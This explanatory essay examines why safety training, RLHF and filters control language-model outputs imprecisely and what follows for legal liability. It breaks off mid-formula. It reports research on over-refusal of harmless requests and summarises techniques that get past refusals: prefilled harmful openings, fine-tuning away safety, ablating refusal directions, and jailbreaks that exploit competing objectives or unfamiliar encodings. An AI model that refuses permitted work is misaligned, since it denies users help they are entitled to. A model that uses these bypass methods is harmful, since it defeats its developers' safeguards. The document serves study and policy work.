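# Why safety training and filters control a language model's outputs imprecisely, and what that means for legal liability

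## The claim, and what a reader needs to know to judge it

A large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon, and often add filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous text when the training fails. Both measures are imprecise. Even after a developer has trained a model not to give a certain dangerous answer, an unusual prompt can often get a very similar answer from it.

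In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib uses that claim about loose control to argue that rules for the most powerful systems will likely have to cover some less dangerous outputs too. How much the claim about control supports depends on what "often" and "very similar" mean, and on whether it describes a model alone or a finished product with all its safeguards switched on.

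Suppose someone asks a chatbot which two cleaning products under a kitchen sink give off a poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, and the labels usually carry the warning anyway. The developer decides that the chatbot should give the warning but decline to explain how to make the gas on purpose. This rule is easy to state in English, but a language model has no place where a programmer could write it down.

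### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, a step called sampling. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the model draws a token that marks the end. Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), a college lecture, describes sampling as the defining feature of how these models write.

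A setting called temperature governs how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. If $z_w$ is the score of token $w$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of $w$ is

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As $T$ approaches zero, the likeliest token takes all the probability and the model always picks it, which engineers call greedy decoding. A high $T$ evens the probabilities out. In the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, another course lecture, the opening "The city of Paris is" continues with the capital of France under greedy decoding and with a string of nonsense under unrestricted sampling. Sampling only from the likelier tokens gives a sensible remark about architecture.

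The model produces a refusal by the same procedure. "I can't help with that" is a sequence of tokens that training has made likely after certain requests. In a simplified case with invented numbers, suppose someone asks how to make the gas on purpose and only two first tokens are possible. At a temperature of 1, the token that opens a refusal has a probability of 95% and the token that opens an answer has 5%. Under the formula, the answer's probability rises to about 19% at a temperature of 2 and falls to about 0.3% at 0.5. Someone who asks the same question ten times at a temperature of 1 has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer.

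Real models behave somewhat like this. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 undisguised harmful requests to four small models, repeating each request under 20 combinations of temperature (from 0 to 1) and random seed. Another language model labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same label every time. These percentages somewhat overstate the danger, because many changes were between refusal and a hedged partial answer, and the least stable requests by far were those touching on copyright, where it is debatable whether an answer does any harm. The labels for requests about self-harm hardly changed.

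Greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) should remove the variation, but Larsen still saw 5% to 12% of requests change label. He attributes this partly to rounding differences in the chips' arithmetic and partly to the labelling model, which sometimes labelled replies inconsistently. Commercial services also give varying answers at that setting, according to Thinking Machines' technical post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

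The effect grows at higher temperatures. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) reran the prompts that seven open models had refused under greedy decoding, this time at a temperature of 2. On a single draw, the models again refused an average of 91.9% of them. Over ten draws, between 14.5% and 38% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. Some of those prompts were harmless and had been refused by mistake, so these figures don't measure how often the models gave dangerous answers. The paper also offers a partial fix, in which the program first starts a greedy reply, returns it if it is a refusal, and otherwise discards it and samples as usual. This raised the share of prompts refused again to 98.3%. Some of the imprecision therefore comes from how a developer runs a model, and the developer can reduce it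 with little extra computation.

No developer can list all the permitted outputs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. Salib contrasts language models with the early video game Pong, whose programmers chose the size of the court and the speed of the ball and wrote rules to match. A language model's rules emerge from training as billions of numbers, called weights, which so far nobody can read well enough to predict what the model will write. The formula above also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Many systems exclude the least likely tokens before the draw, but this doesn't reliably exclude dangerous continuations, which may be quite probable.

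### The layers of control

A user deals with more than the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system. ChatGPT is a system, which combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access and, often, its own safeguards. A fully equipped system would handle the question about cleaning products in four layers.

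The prompt first goes through a filter, a separate classifier that is often much smaller than the main model and scores the request for harmfulness. If the score is above a threshold, the system can reject the request before the main model responds. The cleaning question would probably pass, and it should, because a filter strict enough to block it would also block a parent whose child has just emptied two bottles of cleaner into a bucket.

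Then the model itself replies. Its developer has put it through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people are likely to prefer. The model's probabilities after training determine how likely the user is to get a warning, a recipe or a refusal.

An output filter checks what the model writes. Some filters wait for the whole reply, while others score it token by token and can stop it partway, as Howard and colleagues note of Constitutional Classifiers, a 2025 design. Unlike a prompt filter, an output filter can catch a recipe however innocent the question looked, though it can miss one written in a form it does not recognise.

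Last, the developer can monitor conversations for signs of misuse and close the accounts of people who seem intent on it. This may prevent the next attempt, but it cannot retract an answer someone has already read.

Engineers call this arrangement defence-in-depth. It uses several independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others still work. The protection depends heavily on that independence. If the prompt filter, the model and the output filter each let through one dangerous request in ten, and their failures are unrelated, one request in a thousand gets past all three. If the same odd wording gets past all of them, the figure stays at one in ten. Real systems are presumably somewhere in between. Bengio and colleagues judge that layered systems have improved, but that developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and plainly harmful outputs, such as instructions for committing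 crimes.

Some models have fewer than four layers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run it without a filter or monitoring. Only the refusal training remains, and a user with some skill can train that away too. The experiments by Larsen and by Howard and colleagues both used models without filters or monitoring. Their results are therefore evidence about refusal training, but they reveal very little about how often a commercial product with its filters running would let the same answer through.

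An adversarial prompt is an input written to obtain content that the model or its filters are meant to withhold, for example by disguising the request as something else. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a safeguard. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues instead defines jailbreaking by its purpose, so a failed attempt would also count. Separating attempts from successes is more useful for judging the word "often", because a success rate is successes divided by attempts. A jailbreak that works once in ten thousand tries supports a different conclusion from one that works every other time.

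The experiments with repeated sampling show that a model occasionally gives a bad answer even without an adversarial prompt. But ordinary sampling mostly produces variations on replies that were already likely. An adversarial prompt changes the text on which every probability depends, so it can make a very unlikely answer the most likely one.

### What "very similar" can mean

Suppose the chatbot refuses to explain how to make the poisonous gas, the user rewords the request, and this time the chatbot doesn't refuse. Its response could resemble the withheld answer in at least three ways.

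An output could use nearly the same words as the withheld answer. A computer can easily check this if the withheld answer exists somewhere for comparison. But similar wording is a poor guide to danger. A recipe that matches a correct one except for one wrong quantity may be useless, while a text that shares hardly a phrase with the correct recipe may work.

Two sets of instructions could also be called similar if they work equally well, so that a person who follows either one gets the same result. This is the meaning that matters to anyone worried about weapons, but it is hard to test, because telling whether instructions work takes an expert's judgment or an actual trial. Most measurements don't test it. Larsen's label for full compliance applies when the model directly answered the request, whether or not the answer was any good. Howard and colleagues capped replies at 128 tokens, around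 a hundred words, which is enough to see whether a model is refusing but seldom enough for complete instructions.

It could also be neighbouring content, which is an answer of the same kind about something less dangerous. The chatbot might decline to explain the poisonous gas but explain which mixture merely makes the eyes water. Salib uses such neighbours when he discusses tear gas and rat poison alongside VX, a nerve agent. An answer about rat poison may mean that a better prompt would produce the answer about VX. It may equally mean that the developer chose to allow one and block the other, or that the model has a good deal of information about rat poison and nothing usable about VX.

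Salib does not specify which of these he means by "very similar outputs." He probably means instructions that work, because instructions that don't would hardly justify a safety law. Evidence for one meaning is not necessarily evidence for another, though. For example, a study can show that a model will discuss a forbidden topic without showing that it reveals dangerous information.

### Liability for outputs and duties about process

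The law can respond to imprecise control of outputs in two broad ways. Output-based liability attaches a legal consequence to a model's output, however carefully the developer built and tested the model. A duty about process requires the developer to take certain steps, such as testing a model before release, keeping records or publishing a safety plan, and the developer breaks it by not taking them.

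When control is imprecise, a developer can meet its duties about process and still be liable under a strict rule about outputs. For example, it might test its chatbot for months and fix every fault it finds, yet the chatbot still explains the poisonous gas to one user. A careless developer could breach its duties about process but avoid liability under the output rule because its chatbot happens never to give that answer. At scale, the first case is close to inevitable. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. If each of them sent one request, and one request in ten million led to an answer that the law forbids, there would be 70 such answers a week.

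Salib gives a technical reason for regulating outputs regardless. Nobody can write a rule that requires safe weights, because nobody can tell safe weights from unsafe ones by looking at them, and no rule about training data guarantees a safe result. But an inspector can run the model and read what it writes. The law could require a payment for each bad output, or ban the release of a model that regularly produces very dangerous ones. It could also penalize outputs found in testing, before anyone is harmed. Salib compares such rules to emissions standards, which limit what a car emits and let the carmaker decide how to meet the limit.

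The comparison with car emissions is partly sound, because emissions also depend on the user. Unlike drivers, however, some users of language models spend weeks searching for a prompt that produces harmful text, and a rule about outputs has to specify whether the developer is liable for text obtained that way. Duties about process avoid this difficulty, but best practice for safeguards is still unsettled, so a legislator who writes today's methods into law may end up requiring the wrong ones.

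A rule about outputs must also define which outputs it covers, so the choice between meanings of "similar" has practical consequences. A rule that forbids one particular text doesn't cover a paraphrase. A rule that forbids working instructions requires someone to prove in each case that the instructions work. Extending the rule to neighbouring content makes it much easier to enforce, but also forbids some harmless answers, quite possibly including the one about the kitchen sink.

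## How RLHF and refusal training change what a model says

After its first round of training, a language model continues text the way similar text on the internet continues. The internet has many warnings about mixing cleaning products and a fair number of explanations of how doing so makes poisonous gas, so a model asked how to make the gas would sometimes give a warning and sometimes an explanation. RLHF makes the response the developer wants more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF procedure before proposing a shortcut.

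First, developers hire annotators, sometimes highly trained professionals, to write examples of good replies, and train the model to imitate them. The examples can include declining certain requests. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains this step for a legal audience. The resulting model is called the reference model.

Next, the reference model writes two replies to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developer fits a reward model to them. This is a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that scores and choices are related by

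$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the replies and $r$ is the score. Only the gap between the two scores matters. With no gap, the choice is a coin toss. A gap of 5 means that people pick the higher-scoring reply 99.3% of the time.

In the last stage the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The objective is

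$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\, y\sim \pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and the model's replies. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

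Training penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original version because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people compared. Without this penalty, training could push the model towards strange replies that happen to score well, or towards giving the same high-scoring reply over and over.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

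The star marks the best possible model under the objective, and the sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities of all replies to a prompt add up to 1. Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score.

### A case with two answers

Suppose the model can reply to the request for the gas in only two ways, with a harmful answer or a refusal. The reference model gives the harmful answer 20% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. If the reward model scores the refusal 5 points higher, the harmful answer's weight is $0.2 \times e^{-5}$, or about 0.0013, against 0.8 for the refusal. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the harmful answer's probability is about 0.17%, or one reply in 600.

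Suppose someone rewords the request so that the harm is hard to see, and the gap falls to 0.5. For simplicity, the reference model still gives the harmful answer 20% of the time. The weight is now $0.2 \times e^{-0.5}$, about 0.12, and the probability after training is about 13%, so the training has had very little effect. The table shows the results for other gaps.

| Reward gap in favour of the refusal | How often people would pick the refusal | Probability of the harmful answer after training |
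|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 29% |

The exponential factor is never zero, so RLHF cannot remove an answer that the reference model might have given. It can make a harmful answer rarer, but only to the extent that the reward model scores that answer lower. In the last row, the reward model scores the harmful answer higher than the harmless one, so training makes the harmful answer more common.

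Training harder doesn't help much where the harm goes unrecognised. If the developer halves $\beta$, the harmful answer to the plain request becomes about 150 times rarer, at roughly one reply in 88,000, but the harmful answer to the reworded request falls only from 13% to 8% of replies. A developer who tests only with plain requests would see a large improvement and might reasonably conclude that the problem was solved.

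Real training only approximates this solution. The derivation assumes that the probabilities of a model's replies can be set to any values, independently for each prompt. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change that fixes one reply can disturb another. The rescaling also requires a sum over every possible reply, and there are far too many to compute, so engineers work from samples. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate a tendency, and a real model could do better or worse. Direct preference optimization, the shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues propose, adjusts the model from the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, but it has the same objective, so it has the same limits.

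### Where the score goes wrong

The reward gap depends on people's comparisons, which are expensive to collect. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that training sets for reward models are therefore usually small, which makes it easy for the reward model to pick up incidental patterns of style, such as labellers' tendency to prefer longer replies. Nobody can collect comparisons for every way of asking about the gas, so the score for an unusual wording is an extrapolation.

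Labellers also make mistakes through haste, or honestly disagree. Suppose the refusal is better, but they prefer the harmful answer in one comparison in ten. A reward model that fits these comparisons exactly will have a gap of about 2.2 (the second row of the table). The harmful answer is then 16 times as likely as it would be with a gap of 5, even though nobody disguised anything. A lower $\beta$ can compensate for this, but it also magnifies the labellers' other mistakes.

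The reward model is a proxy for human judgment. To check how good a proxy it is, Wu and colleagues took a standard test, in which a reward model must score the better of two replies higher, and altered the prompts and replies in 28 ways that should not affect the ranking. Some alterations were paraphrases or typing errors, and others were more contrived. Ten of the highest-ranked reward models all lost accuracy. On mathematical problems, changing the layout of the final answer cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%. After some alterations, the models ranked the pairs correctly less than half the time.

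The safety figures come from a reward model the team trained itself, which ranked 84.6% of the original safety comparisons correctly and 75.3% of the altered ones. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, about twice as much as in any other category. The model's training data contained no explicit safety examples, so commercial reward models probably do better. When the team trained a version to give paraphrases similar scores, the loss from paraphrasing fell to 3.9 points, but overall accuracy on the altered safety comparisons was slightly lower, at 73.1%.

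A single score also has to cover every quality of a reply. A labeller who compares two replies about cleaning products may care whether each is useful, polite and safe, but the comparison records only which reply won. If the developer adds many comparisons in which a refusal wins, refusals will score higher on every request that looks similar, including one from a parent whose child has just mixed two cleaning products. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how too much weight on harmlessness produces needless refusals and too much on helpfulness lets dangerous detail through.

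### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal is the easier of these two errors to measure, because researchers can publish the prompts. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 questions that sounded dangerous but that human annotators had judged safe to answer. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of them and Llama 3.1 405B with 56.3%. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half. Larger models did not always comply more often, since a Llama model with 1 billion weights complied with more of the questions than the one with 405 billion.

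These rates greatly overstate how often an ordinary user is refused. The team had one language model write questions meant to provoke refusals, then kept only those that at least one model refused. A fixed group of models refused an average of 40% of these questions, compared with 12% and 6% of the prompts in two older collections of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which used questions about military law that were not chosen to provoke refusals, found refusal rates of 1.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B and 1.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

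The *FalseReject* results do show that training leads models to refuse at very different points. *RefusalBench*, by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, found even larger differences in biology. It gave 19 models 141 protein-design tasks in sets of three. Within each set the task stayed the same, but the protein was a harmless human one, one from a dangerous germ, or one from a toxin or an organism under strict legal control. Every prompt presented the task as legitimate research. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, with Kimi K2.6 the highest. Since a third of the tasks involved harmless human proteins, a model that refuses 95% of all the tasks must refuse more than four-fifths of the harmless ones.

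A model can refuse often without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones, so Weidener and colleagues also subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless proteins from its rate on the most dangerous group. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, at 79 percentage points, though it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. A weakness of this measure is that it counts every refusal in the most dangerous group as correct, even though a researcher developing an antidote to a toxin would have a legitimate reason to ask about it.

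Some of these refusals didn't come from training. Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals from Anthropic's models mostly to the service around the model, because almost all of them fell under a single reason and followed a few fixed templates. They look like they came from filters, which also produce false positives. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates refusals by the model from blocks by the service for 16 models. It finds no service blocks for the open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen, so their refusals are better evidence about training.

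Developers can reduce over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on general data plus 1,300 examples of careful answers to suspicious-sounding questions. The share of harmless questions that got a full or a safe partial answer rose from 57% to 99%, and the model handled harmful requests as well as before. But the test questions came from the same generator as the training examples. On another team's questions, the share rose less, from 45% to 65%. This suggests that the improvement depends on how well the training data covers the kinds of questions the model is asked.

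Henderson and colleagues warn that liability may encourage developers to block too much. A developer worried about defamation could train its chatbot to write only pleasant things about everyone, which is technically much easier than making it accurate. Users would then get a misleading account of historical figures who did terrible things.

### Training from a written policy

In classic RLHF, a model can learn the developer's rule only from thousands of separate choices by people who may each understand it differently. Several later methods include the text of the rule in training.

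In the first of these, Constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. The model answers a prompt, receives the constitution, checks its answer against the principles and writes a better version. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Henderson and colleagues explain that the method is attractive because a model can produce far more feedback than human labellers can. This helps when labels are sparse and probably makes them more consistent, but a model that fails to detect a disguised harm will also fail to correct it.

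OpenAI went further with deliberative alignment, which it used for o1 and o3, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before a final answer. According to Yuan and colleagues, the developer first attaches the relevant safety policy to a prompt and tells a model to consult it. The developer then records the reasoning and the answer, uses another model to discard unsafe answers, and removes the policy from the prompt. The model trains on the remaining examples, so it learns to reason from the policy even when the prompt doesn't include it. Reinforcement learning follows, as in RLHF, and rewards the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse.

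That decision still depended on how a request sounded, even though the model reasoned at length before it replied. Yuan and colleagues sent o3 two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics, one worded like a neutral engineering exercise and the other slightly more suggestive of a plan. The model answered the first in full and refused the second.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

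OpenAI responded with a method called safe completions, which it built into GPT-5 in August 2025. Refusal training treats a request as either acceptable or not, whereas safe-completion training is based on whether the answer would do harm. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without the operational detail, or decline and suggest something else.

The reward has two parts. One grader gives the answer a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. The final reward is their product:

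$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose, with invented scores, that a working recipe for the gas has $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$. Its reward, $h \times s$, is 0. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.1. A reply that declines but explains which products to keep apart and what to do after an accident might have $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.6. If the two scores were added, the recipe would get 0.9 and the bare refusal 1.1, which is far too small a difference given the danger. Multiplication also rewards a safe, helpful reply more than a bare refusal, which should reduce over-refusal.

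A recipe looks much the same however the request is worded, so disguising the request should help an attacker less. But the graders are still models and can make mistakes. If the safety grader wrongly scored the recipe 0.9, the recipe's reward would be 0.81, the highest of the three.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that it depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than on whether the user is asking for instructions. The model may therefore describe in broad terms how car thieves work but may not coach a thief. Intent still matters, and the model should refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt someone, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

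OpenAI measured the results itself, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests of unclear intent and by 10 on plainly malicious ones. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so some of the improvement may come from its being a better model overall.

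Yuan and colleagues therefore also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the method of safety training. The gains in this fairer comparison were smaller. The safe-completion version was safer on requests of unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

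The clearest change, again between the two commercial models, was in how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic graders, which OpenAI had built around its own rules. OpenAI recruited the reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and didn't show them its policy, so their ratings are a useful check on the graders. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of the pairs, and the answer from the version trained to refuse more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, against 87% for the other version, but still considered one safe-completion answer in ten unsafe. Because the prompts came from ordinary traffic,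 these figures probably understate what a determined attacker could obtain.

Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic described a preference similar to OpenAI's for helpful answers within policy when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but is meant to make it more constructive, so the field hasn't settled on OpenAI's approach.

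Developers who use safe completions now often train a model to give a general account of a dangerous subject instead of refusing. Such an account is therefore weaker evidence that the training failed.

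## Why refused content stays within reach of another prompt

A chatbot can only warn people about mixing two cleaning products if it has information about what happens when the products are mixed. Refusal training leaves that information in the model and mostly changes which requests lead the chatbot to reveal it.

Researchers have checked this by comparing models before and after training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, cite a finding by Du and colleagues that later training changes a model's internal signal for refusal but keeps its representations of knowledge. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) cites a similar finding by Jain and colleagues that safety training changes the weights very little, just enough to group unsafe requests together.

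Refusal training is also quick to undo. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Six adjustments to the model's weights raised the share of test requests that it gave harmful answers to from 1.5% to 87.9%. A hundred examples can't teach a model much about the 11 kinds of harm in the test, so it had presumably learned most of the material already. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful, though, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

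### How a refusal depends on its opening words

Qi and colleagues also looked at where in a reply safety training has its effect. They compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with versions of the same models that had not been through safety training. They gave both versions of each model the same harmful requests and harmful answers, and measured how much their probabilities for the next token differed at each position in the answer, using the KL divergence. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the version with safety training would continue it much as the version without it would.

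After safety training, Llama opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases, and Gemma opened 96.7% with a single phrase. Versions without this training also usually refused when the researchers started their replies with a phrase like these. The most effective phrase cut these versions' share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin.

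The probability of a whole reply shows why this is fragile. If $h$ is a harmful answer to prompt $x$, $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest, then

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 50% to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 80%. The probability of the whole answer falls from 40% to 0.08%, making it 500 times rarer. But anyone who gets the model past the first token still gets the rest 80% of the time.

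To test this, Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer. The trained Llama model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when they supplied five tokens, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40. Anyone who runs an open model can do the same, and in 2024 Anthropic offered a similar control to users of Claude. Without that control, a user has to find a prompt that makes a compliant opening likely. The result also helps explain why a model that first refuses a request sometimes answers it when sampled again, since the new sample only has to begin with something other than a refusal.

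### Why training has so little effect later on

Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, and they don't naturally write half a harmful answer and then decline to finish it. RLHF doesn't fill this gap, because once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the middle of a harmful answer for the reward model to penalize.

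Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a further reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Even before safety training, a model continues a refusal well once it has started, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. When a model learns by imitation, training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the model already gives that token. That factor is 0.98 if the first word of a refusal has a probability of 2%, but only 0.01 if a later word has a probability of 99%.

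Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for imitation and for direct preference optimization, assuming that after some point in a reply the next token is almost certain. But when they measured next-token probabilities in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off nearer to 0.5 than to 1. At 0.5, training still pushes on a token with half its maximum strength, so the theory explains training's focus on the opening better than it explains why later tokens change so little. The theory also implies that a harmful passage later in a reply can sustain itself in the same way, even after a long refusal.

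Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give a third account in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that early tokens influence everything after them, so the weights behind early tokens receive corrections from many parts of the reply, while the training signal for later tokens is weaker. To find what the training had missed, they listed the tokens that the model gave a higher probability before safety training than after. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were dangerous terms.

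Bach and colleagues then penalized those tokens while Llama 3.1 8B was generating text. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general tests changed by about a point or less. This is good evidence that a developer can stop a harmful answer after it has begun, but weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation of why the training was shallow, because penalizing resemblance to the untrained model might work whatever the cause. The method also requires running two models at once, which adds a lot of computation.

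### How few internal parts carry refusal

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average the activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones, which gives a direction in the space of activations. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing one such direction stops chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

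Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) qualify this finding in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, from help with crime to questions too incomplete to answer, in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But strengthening any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased its refusal.

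Removing the direction for safety refusals had a narrower effect. It nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Safety refusals therefore seem to share a weak point, even if other refusals rely partly on something else.

Other researchers have found that safety behaviour can depend on a small part of a model. Nguyen and colleagues report that one team traced it in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They report that another team found as few as 5% of neurons had over 90% of the causal effect on safety, and a third found that changing a single neuron was enough to get past the safeguards. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that a small fraction of attention heads in reasoning models works strongly against refusal.

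Editing activations requires access to the model's weights, so none of these experiments directly measures what a user could do with a prompt. But Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found that activations point less towards refusal when a model processes a jailbreak prompt. A prompt can therefore weaken the same signal that researchers remove by editing activations.

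A model can still detect the harm when that signal weakens. *Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represents the request as harmful but answers it anyway. For those jailbreaks, strengthening the link between recognition and refusal would probably help more than further training in recognising danger.

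### Conflicting goals and unfamiliar inputs

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered an older explanation, based on what developers train models to do. It proposed that safety training fails for two reasons, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. Training penalizes the model for ignoring harmless instructions, so a prompt can combine a harmful request with innocent-looking instructions that the model cannot follow if it refuses. Whether it refuses depends on which part of the training is stronger in that case. This fits the findings about opening words, since an instruction that rules out the usual opening of a refusal removes most of what the safety training added.

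Mismatched generalization arises because a model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. A large model learns rare languages and odd encodings from the internet, but most examples of refusals are in ordinary prose. The model can therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the reward gap in favour of refusing would be small or absent for such a request.

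Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests based on the developers' own safety tests and 317 others that both models refused when asked plainly. Their attacks got on-topic answers to all of the first group and to more than 96% of the requests overall. When they replaced the crucial instruction with a neutral one, or reversed it, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, so the attacks probably did not work just because the prompts were long or strange.

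Both models are long out of date, and the researchers didn't score the answers for accuracy, so the percentages indicate little about what a user could obtain today. The argument about scale holds up better. Making a model larger doesn't resolve the conflict between its training goals. A larger model also understands more kinds of input, and more of them fall outside its safety training unless that training expands too. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simpler safeguard will miss requests that the model can understand.

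The evidence for the two explanations is mostly that attacks designed around them work, which does not show that they cover every failure. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called them a prominent hypothesis and described the causes as insufficiently understood.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, no training that makes a behaviour rare but not impossible can withstand every prompt.

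They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P=\alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

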